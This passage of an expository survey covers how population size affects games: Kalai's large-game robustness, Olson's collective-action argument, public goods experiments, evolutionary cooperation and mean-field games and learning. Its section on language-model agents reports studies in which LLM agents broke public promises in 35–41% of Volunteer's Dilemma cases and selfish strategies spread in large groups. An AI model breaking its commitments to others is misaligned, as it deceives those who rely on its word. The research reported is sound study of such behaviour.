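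- There is a fixed, finite list of possible actions and of possible player types. A type is what a player privately knows or prefers.
- The players' types are independent of one another.
- A player's payoff depends on the others only through the proportions of each type making each choice.
- Small changes in those proportions cause only small changes in payoffs.

*Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) describes a later version of the result that doesn't require interchangeable players, as long as no player can change another's payoff much. It also links the result to fault tolerance, because a player's equilibrium strategy in these games stays close to optimal even if some of the others behave arbitrarily. The number of arbitrary players that the equilibrium can tolerate grows in proportion to the population.

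The theorem doesn't guarantee that every equilibrium is sensible. In another of Kalai's examples, a million women choose a computer and then a million men do. Everyone wants to match as many people as possible, but the women slightly prefer M and the men slightly prefer I. With one woman and one man, the woman can choose M and rely on the man to follow. With a million of each, if everyone expects I, a woman who switches alone is worse off. At least a million players would have to depart from I before it stopped being the best choice for someone, so one person can't overturn the convention, even though the women would prefer M.

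### When one choice still matters

Population size is a poor guide to influence when agents differ greatly in size. Suppose one of the hundred Cournot firms has a cost of 10 per unit and the other 99 have a cost of 50. The equilibrium price is about 50.10. The low-cost firm sells about 40 units and each of the others sells about 0.1. Each small firm has almost no influence, but the large one keeps the price at five times its cost. Aumann accepted that the continuum model doesn't fit markets with a firm like General Motors and suggested a mixed model, with a few significant traders among a continuum of small ones. According to *Atoms Revisited*, the core of such a market should contain outcomes that are not competitive equilibria.

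An agent can also matter because the others care what it does. Kalai imagines one expert who picks a computer and a crowd of buyers who want to match the expert's choice. Buyers who can see that choice all follow it, while buyers who can't see it can only guess, so the order of moves matters however many buyers there are. This game violates the fourth condition because a change in one person's choice can move everyone else's payoff from 0 to 1.

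An agent with more votes doesn't always have more influence. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a council whose four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three can form a majority, so those three have equal power. The member with 2 votes can never change the result.

Close contests are another exception. Ord recounts that in 1985 a single vote in one district decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had 2,461,708 voters. A majority vote breaks Kalai's fourth condition at exactly 50%, where a tiny change in the votes reverses the result. Kalai showed that payoffs need to change smoothly only near the outcome that players expect, so the robustness result can still hold for an election that everyone expects to end 60 to 40. It is not guaranteed for one that looks tied.

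Large numbers also stop making behaviour predictable when agents' choices are correlated. Gradwohl and Kalai describe people deciding whether to go out on the night of a television programme, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Two-thirds know which it is, and they stay in if it is good and go out if it is bad. The other third don't care about the programme and want to go out only if fewer than half of the other people do. They should therefore go out if the programme is good and stay in if it is bad. But they don't know which it is, so each of them has an even chance of regretting their choice. Regret is just as likely in a population of a million, because the uncertainty about the programme doesn't average out.

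Agents that follow the same decision rule are an extreme case. Suppose one program sets output for all 100 identical Cournot firms and takes into account that every copy will choose the same amount. It would choose 0.45 units per firm, for a total of 45 and a price of 55, the same as a monopoly. A firm that abandoned the program could raise its profit from about 20 to about 516 by making 22.7 units, so the high price would last only while the firms kept using the program.

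*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) includes the extreme case of an election in which everyone always votes the same way. If 10,000 voters all follow one rule, a single voter who breaks it never changes the result, but a change to the rule changes every vote. Copies of one language model could come close to this case because they tend to give the same answers.

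## Is cooperation harder in larger groups?

In this section, cooperating means giving something up to benefit the whole group. Agents might stop cooperating if each one's influence shrinks as the population grows. The philosopher David Hume argued that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails if either pulls out, but that a thousand people would each try to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson generalised this idea in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that members of a large group each receive so little of the benefit that hardly any of them will contribute. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues note in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* that climate change will be exceedingly hard to solve if Olson is right.

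Economists usually test the argument with the linear public goods game. Each of N members starts a round with one unit of money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. Every member, including those who gave nothing, then receives m for each unit in the fund. If m is below 1 and mN is above 1, giving a unit costs the giver 1 − m but leaves the group with more money. With four members and m = 0.3, for example, giving one unit costs the giver 0.7 and pays the group 1.2 in total.

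A selfish member who plays only once gives nothing in a group of any size. Group size matters in other ways, depending on whether members have to divide the benefit. Any number of people can use a flood warning, so m, each member's return per unit given, can stay at 0.3 as the group grows, and a unit given to a group of 100 returns 30 in total. A cash grant has to be divided, so if each unit given always returns 1.2 in total, m falls from 0.3 with four members to 0.012 with 100.

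Olson's argument is strongest when the benefit is divided among the members. Suppose each unit given returns 5 units in total, split equally. In a group of four, each member's share, m, is 1.25, so even selfish people will give because they get back more than they gave. In a group of six, m is 0.83, so selfish people won't give because they would lose by it.

### Cooperation in repeated games

When a group meets repeatedly, its members can react to what others did before. Suppose everyone gives a full unit in every round until someone fails to, after which nobody ever gives again. While everyone gives, each member receives mN per round. A member who keeps the unit receives 1 + m(N − 1) in that round, a gain of 1 − m, but only 1 in every later round, a loss of mN − 1 per round.

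The choice depends on patience, written δ, which is the value a member places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a unit is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later. All the future losses are then worth (mN − 1)δ/(1 − δ) today. Giving is the better choice if this is at least 1 − m, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1))

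Suppose each unit a member contributes returns m = 0.3 units to every member. To sustain cooperation, four members then need a patience (the weight each puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's) of at least 0.78. If m stays at 0.3, 100 members need only about 0.02, because a member who keeps a unit gains 0.7 once but loses 29 in every later round, when the others stop contributing. If the benefit is divided among the N members, so that m = 1.2/N, 100 members need 0.83, and groups of any size need less than 0.84.

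Size alone is not much of an obstacle to cooperation if everyone notices when anyone fails to contribute, even if they don't know who it was. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) point out in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that one yes-or-no signal per round can be enough to support cooperation in a group of any size.

### When observation is noisy

That result no longer holds if contributions sometimes fail by accident. If each intended contribution has a 1% chance of failing, all of them arrive in 96% of rounds in a group of four, in 37% in a group of 100, and in about one round in 23,000 in a group of 1,000. A group of 100 that stopped cooperating after the first failure would last less than two rounds on average.

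The group could instead stop cooperating only when the number of missing contributions reaches a threshold. But then one member's decision to keep a unit rarely determines whether cooperation ends. With 100 members and a threshold of five, accidents alone end cooperation in 0.34% of rounds, and a member who deliberately keeps a unit raises that chance by 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 members and a threshold of 20, accidents alone end cooperation about as often, but deliberately keeping a unit raises the chance by only about 0.35 points.

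The table shows the least patience that makes giving worthwhile, assuming that the group chooses whichever threshold requires the least.

| Members | m = 0.3, no accidents | m = 0.3, 1% accidents | m = 1.2/N, no accidents | m = 1.2/N, 1% accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.99998 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1 minus about 10⁻²⁹ |

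When m is fixed, accidents do little harm. Cooperation in a large group is so valuable that even a small risk of ending it deters members from keeping their units. The required patience is lowest under strict thresholds, which accidents would soon trigger, but a looser threshold can also work. With 100 members and a threshold of six, accidents end cooperation about once in 1,900 rounds, and the required patience is 0.90.

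When the benefit is divided, the same accidents make cooperation practically impossible in a large group. An agent with a patience of 0.99998 values a payoff 40,000 rounds away at about 40% of the same payoff today. No real agent could be patient enough for the group of 1,000.

Theorists had proved general results of this kind decades earlier. Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) found conditions under which, as the population grows and patience stays fixed, agents in a repeated game behave almost as they would in a single round. Their main condition was that a small change in the overall pattern of behaviour only slightly changes the information agents receive. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky (2000) showed something similar for games in which chance affects each agent's outcome separately. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches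 the same conclusion through differential privacy, a data-protection standard under which one person's data barely affects what others can learn. The title refers to "folk theorems", which show that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome.

Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience (δ), group size (N) and information (C) change together, where C is roughly the number of bits per round that the public signal carries about what individual members did. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, members do almost what they would do in a single round, so doubling the group without changing its members' patience roughly doubles the information needed for cooperation. This requirement is nearly exact, because cooperation is possible in a broad class of games when that ratio multiplied by log N is close to zero. Both results assume that each agent's payoff per round has an upper limit that doesn't depend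 on N, so they apply to a divided benefit but not to a fixed m, where the gains from cooperation grow with the group.

The patience needed for cooperation also depends on how the group punishes. If every member suffers when contributions fall short, this patience, measured as 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with N. Random checks require much less patience. If the group of 100 with a divided benefit checks five random members per round and permanently excludes anyone found not to have contributed, a δ of about 0.99 is enough, instead of 0.99998. A group of 1,000 needs the same δ if it checks 50 members per round, but 0.999 if it checks only five.

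Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that works this way is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors their sales and can fine those who break its rules, search their premises, impound their syrup and eventually seize their farms. Fear that the whole cartel would collapse doesn't seem to be why members obey.

Targeted punishment also helps when some members would never cooperate. If 1% of people always keep their money, a group of four usually contains none of them, but a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains some. In related work, Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that if a group can't punish such "bad apples" without hurting everyone else about as much, the other members do better by behaving like them, and nobody cooperates.

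### Experiments with groups of 4 to 100 people

The early experiments on group size compared groups of 4 and 10. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when each member's return fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, they found no sign that group size alone reduced giving.

Ten people may have been too few to behave like a crowd, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each round, each student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. Most experiments took place over several days and paid in extra course credit instead of money, which made large groups affordable.

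When a token in the group account returned 0.30 of its private value to each member, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 0.75, group size made no visible difference. In the later rounds, groups of 100 still gave about 30–40% of their tokens, even though 35–45% of their members failed to log in each round and were counted as giving nothing. Those who did log in must have given roughly half of their tokens or more.

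Isaac and colleagues noticed that a fixed return makes cooperation far more valuable in a large group. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation would earn each member an extra 10 cents per round in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100. They also calculated the share of tokens the other members must give for a full contributor to do at least as well as if nobody gave. This share equals the ratio in the patience condition, (1 − m)/(m(N − 1)), so at 0.30 it is 78% in a group of four and 2% in a group of 100. To test whether this share affects giving, they cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, which raised the share to 83%. As they had predicted, giving declined sharply over the ten rounds.

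Weimann and colleagues tested much lower returns, closer to the situation Olson had in mind. They connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash. The 5,160 participants each played a ten-round game, with 1.20 euros to keep or give in each round. The table shows the average share they gave, with each figure based on eight groups.

| Members | m = 0.02 | m = 0.04 | m = 0.06 | m = 0.12 | m = 0.25 |
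|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | | | 26.9% |
| 20 | | | 12.0% | | |
| 30 | | 10.3% | 19.5% | 25.6% | |
| 40 | | 15.5% | 19.0% | 30.6% | |
| 60 | 11.1% | 20.2% | 26.0% | | |
| 100 | 13.4% | 22.8% | | | |

Two findings contradict Olson's prediction. First, groups of 100 gave 22.8% on average, even though each member got back only 4 cents per euro given. This was not significantly different from the 26.9% given by groups of eight, whose members got back 25 cents. Second, larger groups usually gave more when the return was the same. At a return of 4 cents, giving rose from 10.3% in groups of 30 to 22.8% in groups of 100.

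Other results fit Olson's hypothesis better. Halving the return from 0.04 to 0.02 cut giving by more than 40% in groups of 60 and 100. Groups of 100 with the lower return first gave 32.1% but gave only 3.7% in the last round, compared with 12.6% in groups of eight. Weimann and colleagues say their results clearly reject Olson's hypothesis, but that conclusion looks too strong given the last-round results.

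The table also covers the case where a fixed total benefit is divided among the group. Size made almost no difference when each unit given produced 1.2 units in total. Groups of 20, 30 and 60, with returns of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, gave 12.0%, 10.3% and 11.1%. But when each unit produced 2 units in total, groups of eight gave 26.9% and groups of 100 gave 13.4%, as Olson would expect.

The patience ratio orders the 13 results fairly well, although patience can't be the whole explanation in a game of known length. Giving was lowest, at 10–12%, in the three settings where the ratio is about 0.83, and highest, at 30.6%, in the one where it is 0.19. Weimann and colleagues prefer to use the gap between m and 1/N, which they interpret as how obvious it is that everyone gains from cooperation. A formula based on this gap fitted best in most of their comparisons. Groups of 100 at m = 0.02 and groups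 of 20 at m = 0.06 both have a gap of 0.01, which explains why they behaved alike.

Selfish players should give nothing in any of these experiments. They know which round is last and have no reason to give in it, so they have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. People who do give must have other motives or reason differently. Isaac and colleagues suggest fairness, satisfaction from contributing, and the hope of encouraging others to give. These motives don't have to weaken as the group grows, which may be why group size has a much smaller effect than Olson expected.

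### Evolution in finite populations

Cooperation can also spread without any agent reasoning about incentives, if successful strategies produce more copies of themselves. The relevant group here is the whole population, since each game may involve only two agents.

*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a population of constant size N. At each step, one agent reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. One strategy always defects. Another, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector playing a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

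In a ten-round game, two tit-for-tat players score 30 each and two defectors score 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player scores 9 and the defector 14. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than defecting only if more than 1 in 17 of the population plays it. In an infinite population, a single tit-for-tat player never reaches that share, so the strategy dies out.

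In a finite population, tit-for-tat can become common enough by luck to do better than defection. In a population of N agents, a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to its success has a 1/N chance that its descendants eventually take over, because every agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Nowak and colleagues say that selection favours a strategy if its chance is higher than 1/N. Under their one-third law, in a large population where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, a single tit-for-tat player has a higher than 1/N chance if tit-for-tat starts to do better than defection at a share of less than one third of the population. The law applies to any two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves.

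With these payoffs, the necessary share is exactly one third in a three-round game, so tit-for-tat is favoured only in longer games. The population also has to be large enough, because in a very small one, helping an opponent means helping a large part of the competition. The minimum is four agents for ten-round games and ten for four-round games.

A population can also be too large for cooperation to start easily, if payoffs have a fixed effect on reproduction. Tit-for-tat becomes the better strategy once about 6 players use it in a population of 100, but in a population of 10,000 it needs about 590. Selection works against it below those numbers. Cooperation therefore starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. Size can also determine which strategy is safe from replacement. For one pair of strategies, Nowak and colleagues found that one was safe in populations of up to 52 and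 the other in populations of 13 or more.

### Language-model agents

Group size has made little difference to how language-model agents behave when the groups are small. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in six games, including public goods and shared-resource games. They scored behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. The estimated effect of group size was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero, though they caution that they tried only a narrow range of sizes. The choice of game mattered far more. Play was close to the group's best outcome 64% of the time in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward, but only 2.4% of the time in the public goods game.

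*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often nine models broke public promises in groups of 3 to 10. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone benefits if someone makes a sacrifice, agents broke their promises in 35–41% of cases at every group size. The rates in the other two games showed no trend with group size either.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups, of up to 256 agents. Calling a model for every move would have been expensive, so for each game they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 strategies that put the group first and 512 that put the agent itself first, then turn them into code. Each group played 20 rounds of a game, and agents could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

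Larger groups did worse in some conditions even before any strategies spread. In the shared-resource game, where taking too much now leaves less for later, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four however they were mixed. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every agent used a group-minded strategy. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies still did well in large groups as long as nearly every agent used them.

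Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and the attitude of a more successful user. Selfish strategies came to dominate in groups of 64, and welfare collapsed. The table shows welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best. In the collective-risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of its members contribute.

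| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-first agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-first agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to differences in the share of cooperators between groups. In their public goods game, a defector always earns one point more per round than a cooperator in the same group, so cooperators can come out ahead overall only if they often play with one another. If 40% of users have cooperative agents, the makeup of random groups of four varies widely, and about 1 in 40 of these groups is entirely cooperative. In a random group of 64, the share of cooperative agents is typically within about 6 percentage points of 40%, so few groups do much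 better than the rest.

The public goods result doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because each contribution paid out 2 units in total whatever the size of the group. The return to each member therefore fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. Isaac and Walker had found that larger groups of people do worse when the return falls in this way. Willis and colleagues didn't test a constant return of 0.5, which would have given groups of 64 much more to gain from cooperating.

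## How does a mean-field approximation replace a population with its average?

When agents respond only to a total, such as the number of cooperators in the last round, a model doesn't need to follow each agent. A mean-field approximation replaces everyone an agent interacts with by the mean field, the average or distribution of what the population does. The model then has only two parts, a typical agent and the crowd, so a million agents are no harder to model than a thousand.

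### From magnets to games

Physicists developed the mean-field approximation for large collections of identical particles that affect one another in the same way. In a magnet, for example, they replaced the separate pulls of an atom's neighbours with one average pull. Agents are harder to model than particles because they plan ahead. A driver picks a road by predicting the traffic, which is made up of other drivers making the same kind of prediction.

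Aumann and Schmeidler had already modelled infinite populations in which everyone chooses once. In the mid-2000s, two groups extended the idea to agents who keep acting while the population changes around them. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions named their models mean-field games in papers published in 2006 and 2007. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed a similar theory around the same time, which they called Nash certainty equivalence.

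*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) describes one of the first examples of a mean field game. An organiser announces a time for a meeting, but the meeting starts only when a certain share of the participants has arrived. Nobody wants to be late or to wait too long, so people plan around the time they expect it to start. If everyone expects 9:10 but enough people arrive only by 9:20, their expectation was wrong. In equilibrium, people's arrivals make the meeting start at the time they expected.

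### What the approximation assumes

The approximation relies on three assumptions:

- Agents have the same options and rewards and are interchangeable. *Leader-Follower Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Graphon Games* (2026) calls these conditions homogeneity and anonymity.
- Each agent's influence is small, so the crowd looks the same whatever one agent does.
- Individual luck averages out, as it does when drivers toss coins independently, so the model can treat the population's distribution as certain.

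The third assumption needs a proof when agents affect one another, because interaction could correlate their random outcomes. Mathematicians call the theorems that provide such proofs "propagation of chaos", where chaos means independence. Roughly, if agents start out independent and interact only through the average, any small group of them stays almost independent when the population is large.

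A snowstorm that slows every driver at once doesn't average out. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026), such a shared shock can keep agents correlated even in an infinite population. The theory can include such shocks, but the mean field then becomes random, and agents may need to observe it instead of predicting it in advance.

The approximation also saves computation. Carmona and Laurière note that simulating one time step for N agents takes work that grows with N² if the computer goes through every pair, but only in proportion to N if agents interact through a few averages.

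### Two conditions and a loop

A mean-field game has an equilibrium when two conditions hold together. An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation at each time step. The mean field, ν, gives the share of the population in each situation taking each action at each step. J(π; ν) is the total reward that one agent can expect from following π while the population behaves as ν describes. M(π) is the mean field that results if everyone follows π. A policy π* and a mean field ν* form an equilibrium if:

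Optimality: J(π*; ν*) ≥ J(π; ν*) for every policy π

Consistency: ν* = M(π*)

Optimality is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium. Consistency requires the crowd that agents respond to to be the crowd they actually form. The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is a loop:

1. Guess the population's distribution at every time step.
2. Find one agent's best policy, holding that guess fixed.
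3. Compute the distribution that would result if everyone used that policy.
4. Stop if the result matches the guess. Otherwise, use the result as the new guess and return to step 2.

Guo and Laurière apply this approximation to an epidemic. In each period, people choose whether to go out or stay in. Staying in carries a small penalty, and a healthy person who goes out risks infection in proportion to the share of people infected. Suppose 10% are infected, the risk is 0.8 times that share, or 8%, and 30% of infected people recover each period. If everyone goes out, the infected share in the next period is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 14.2%. If half of the healthy people stay in, it is 10.6%.

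Step 3 repeats this calculation from the first period to the last, while step 2 works backwards from the last period. The best choice in the last period is easy to find, because infection would have no later consequences and so nobody has a reason to avoid it. The best choice in the period before depends on what being healthy or infected will be worth in the last period, and so on back to the start. Neither step uses the number of people.

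### Two roads

Suppose drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it, and road B takes 20 + 10(1 − x) minutes. If one road were faster, drivers on the other would switch, so an infinite population settles where the times are equal:

10 + 20x = 20 + 10(1 − x)

This gives x = 2/3, and everyone's journey takes 23.3 minutes.

The loop doesn't reach this answer, because even a tiny difference in travel time sends every driver to the faster road. If the first guess is that nobody uses A, A takes 10 minutes and B takes 30, so every driver's best response is A. With everyone on A, A takes 30 minutes and B takes 20, so the best response is B. The next guess is again that nobody uses A, and the loop repeats forever.

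One remedy is fictitious play, in which each guess is the average of all the responses so far. Starting from the same guess, the average share on A is 1 after one round, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three. At 2/3, both roads take equally long, so any split is a best response. If drivers always choose A when the times are equal, the average moves to 3/4, then 3/5, then back to 2/3. The next swings, to 5/7 and 5/8, are smaller.

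Another remedy is damping, which moves the guess only part of the way towards the latest response. If it moves 10% of the way each time, the guess ends up close to the equilibrium but keeps moving between 0.6 and 0.7.

A finite population can't always split exactly two to one, and each driver now has some effect on travel times. The table shows every split from which no driver gains by switching.

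| Drivers | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 22 | 24 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 7 | 24 | 23 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 666 | 23.32 | 23.34 | 23.33 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 23.34 | 23.33 | 23.34 |
| Infinite | two-thirds | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |

With only two drivers, one takes A and the other takes B. The driver on B would prefer A's 20 minutes, but switching would raise A's time to 30. Mean-field theory would predict the behavior of this pair poorly, but with a thousand drivers its prediction is off by less than one car.

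Drivers who can't coordinate could instead each take A with probability 2/3. The average journey would then take 26.7 minutes with two drivers, 24 with ten and 23.34 with a thousand, because chance sometimes puts too many cars on one road. No driver could do better by departing from this rule, whatever the population size, but only because each road happens to take 30 minutes when everyone uses it. In general, an agent in a finite population can gain something by departing from a mean-field policy. A policy's exploitability is the most that one agent could gain by departing from it. For example, if everyone in the infinite population took A, the exploitability would be 10 minutes.

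### When a planner chooses for everyone

The equilibrium is not the best outcome for the drivers as a group. The average journey takes x(10 + 20x) + (1 − x)(20 + 10(1 − x)) = 30x² − 30x + 30 minutes, which reaches its minimum of 22.5 minutes at x = 1/2. A planner would therefore send half of the drivers down each road, although those on A would take 20 minutes and those on B 25.

Without a toll, drivers on B would switch to A. Each switch would save the driver 5 minutes, add a total of 10 minutes to the journeys of drivers on A, and save those still on B a total of 5. A selfish driver ignores the effects on others. A toll on A that drivers dislike as much as 5 extra minutes would make the even split an equilibrium.

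Mean-field control is the planner's version of the problem. The planner chooses one policy for everyone to follow and takes into account how the crowd changes as a result. In the notation above, the two problems are:

Mean-field game: find π* such that π* maximises J(π; ν*), where ν* = M(π*)

Mean-field control: find π that maximises J(π; M(π))

In a mean-field game, the crowd stays fixed while an agent compares policies, whereas in mean-field control the crowd changes with the policy. *Mean Field Game and Control for Switching Hybrid Systems* (2024) notes that control is therefore an ordinary optimisation problem, with no need to guess the crowd's behaviour and check that the guess matches the result. The problem is still complicated, and Carmona and Laurière treat it as a decision process in which the state is the population's whole distribution and a planner chooses how the population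 should act.

The usual measure of the gap between the two solutions is the price of anarchy, which *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) adopts from the study of road traffic. It is the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the average cost under the planner. For the infinite population it is 23.33/22.5, or about 1.04. With ten drivers, the worst equilibrium has seven on A and the ratio is about 1.05. With two drivers the ratio is exactly 1, because each driver causes so much of the congestion that they split evenly out of self-interest.

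### Learning with a mean field

The loop requires the formulas for the roads, which agents in reinforcement learning don't know. They typically learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. When other agents are present, that reward also depends on their actions. If 1,000 agents have ten actions each, a complete Q-function needs a value for each of 10^1000 joint choices.

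Yang and colleagues reduced this in 2018 to the agent's own action and the average action of its neighbours. They first assumed that the value splits into pairs. If agent j is in situation s and takes action a_j, the value of the joint choice is the average, over its neighbours k, of a value Q(s, a_j, a_k) that involves only two agents at a time. They then wrote each neighbour's action as the average action ā plus a deviation:

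a_k = ā + δ_k

The value of each pair is then approximately Q(s, a_j, ā), plus a slope multiplied by δ_k, plus a smaller term for curvature. The slope is the same for every neighbour and deviations from an average add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel when the agent averages over its neighbours. This leaves Q(s, a_j, ā) and the curvature terms. Yang and colleagues show that the curvature terms are bounded if the pairwise values change smoothly, and expect these terms to roughly cancel when neighbours are similar.

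In a small example, nine agents on a grid each point up or down. An agent's reward is −2 plus one point for each of its four neighbours that points the same way. If three of the four match, counting each match as 1 and each mismatch as 0 gives an average of 0.75. The neighbours' deviations from that average are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which add up to zero. The reward is 1, exactly what the average gives (−2 + 4 × 0.75).

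With a finite list of actions, the cancellation can always be exact, because an average of pairwise values depends only on the share of neighbours taking each action. The assumption about pairs therefore matters more. It fails, for example, if an attack works only when three neighbours join in together. In practice the method is less restrictive than its derivation, because Yang and colleagues train a neural network that takes the average as an input and could learn such a threshold, although the average doesn't show which neighbours joined in.

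Learning follows a similar loop in which agents act, compute their neighbours' average action, and update their estimates and policies. Yang and colleagues proved that, under strong conditions, the estimates converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. For example, at every stage of training, the equilibrium must be either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, where an agent can only lose by departing from it and can only gain if the others depart. They reported that learning often worked even when this condition did not hold.

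In the first of three kinds of experiment, 100, 500 or 1,000 agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group scored highest when the total was a little above 400. All the methods did well with 100 agents. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field methods learned good allocations and the other four failed to learn at all.

The result for 100 agents is not very informative, because agents choosing at random would total about 450 and score about 98% of the maximum on average. The target didn't grow with the population, so 1,000 random agents, with a total of about 4,500, would score practically nothing. The fixed target therefore made the task harder for larger groups, apart from the increase in the number of joint choices.

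The second experiment tested the method on a model of a magnet with 400 atoms and got nearly the same results as a standard simulation. The third was a battle between two armies of 64 agents. Q-learning with a mean field clearly beat the same algorithm without one. But ordinary Q-learning also beat a different algorithm that used a mean field, so the choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the approximation. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256, so the battles don't show that the advantage depends on having many agents.

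### Algorithms and guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built algorithms for mean-field games with clearer guarantees, but none works for every game. Guo and Laurière prove that an equilibrium exists whenever rewards and the chances of moving between situations change continuously with the mean field. The equilibrium mean field is unique if, as in the road example, crowding always makes a choice less attractive and the crowd doesn't affect how agents move.

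Herds can have several equilibria. In one of Guo and Laurière's examples, animals choose among five places and are safest where the others are. Three of the places are equally good, so there are at least three equilibria, each with the whole herd in one place. For each of these equilibria, they ran an algorithm 20 times from random points nearby. It found the intended equilibrium in 65–75% of runs from the closest starting points and in 25–45% from the furthest. An algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium without showing which one a real herd would reach.

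Crowding and herding also affect whether an algorithm converges. Suppose agents choose between two options, favouring the better one but not always taking it. If crowding makes an option worse, the algorithm always converges to the equilibrium with enough damping. If crowding makes an option better and the pull of the crowd is strong enough, the algorithm moves away from an even split no matter how much damping it has.

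Guo and Laurière compared algorithms on a simulated concert hall, a 15-by-15 grid where people wanted to be near the bottom wall but disliked crowded cells. Each algorithm made 1,000 updates. The plain loop kept oscillating, as it does in the two-road example. When crowding mattered little, online mirror descent did best. It keeps a running total of each action's estimated value and gradually favours the actions with the highest totals. Its exploitability fell to 0.0077 when people always moved where they intended. When crowding mattered ten times as much, the same version of the algorithm stayed far from equilibrium. A version of fictitious play did best in that case, but its exploitability was still 0.53.

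A newer approach combines the two equilibrium conditions into one quantity that is smallest exactly at the equilibria, then reduces it step by step. Guo and Laurière state a guarantee that this method drives exploitability to zero if the rewards and the chances of moving between states are smooth enough and the starting guess is close enough to an equilibrium, even if the equilibrium isn't unique. In 2026, other researchers proposed a search method that minimises exploitability directly and needs no assumptions about crowding, but it has no comparable guarantee.

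A mean-field algorithm can be much faster. For a small road network with 50 drivers, 20 updates took about 120 seconds with an algorithm that handled every driver and 0.076 seconds with a mean-field algorithm. The ratio of about 1,600 is only a rough guide, because Guo and Laurière matched the number of updates but not the accuracy of the results, and the two algorithms worked differently. The mean-field algorithm's time stayed roughly constant from 2 drivers to 50.

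Carmona and Laurière describe proofs that several learning algorithms for mean-field control converge, and estimates of how much data the algorithms need. They caution that such proofs are highly technical and depend on the model. In some settings, the gap between a policy's value in a population of N agents and its mean-field value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

An algorithm may not need to observe the whole population. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) studies a central agent that learns from a sample of k of the other agents. The error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many sampled agents. The bound on the data needed depends on k, not on the size of the population.

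### What an average leaves out

A mean field records how many agents do each thing, so it can't represent a response to one particular agent. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) examines how this affects cooperation. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with finitely many players, but in an infinite population one defector doesn't change the share of cooperators, so nobody reacts. The best response to a population playing tit-for-tat is to defect every time, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

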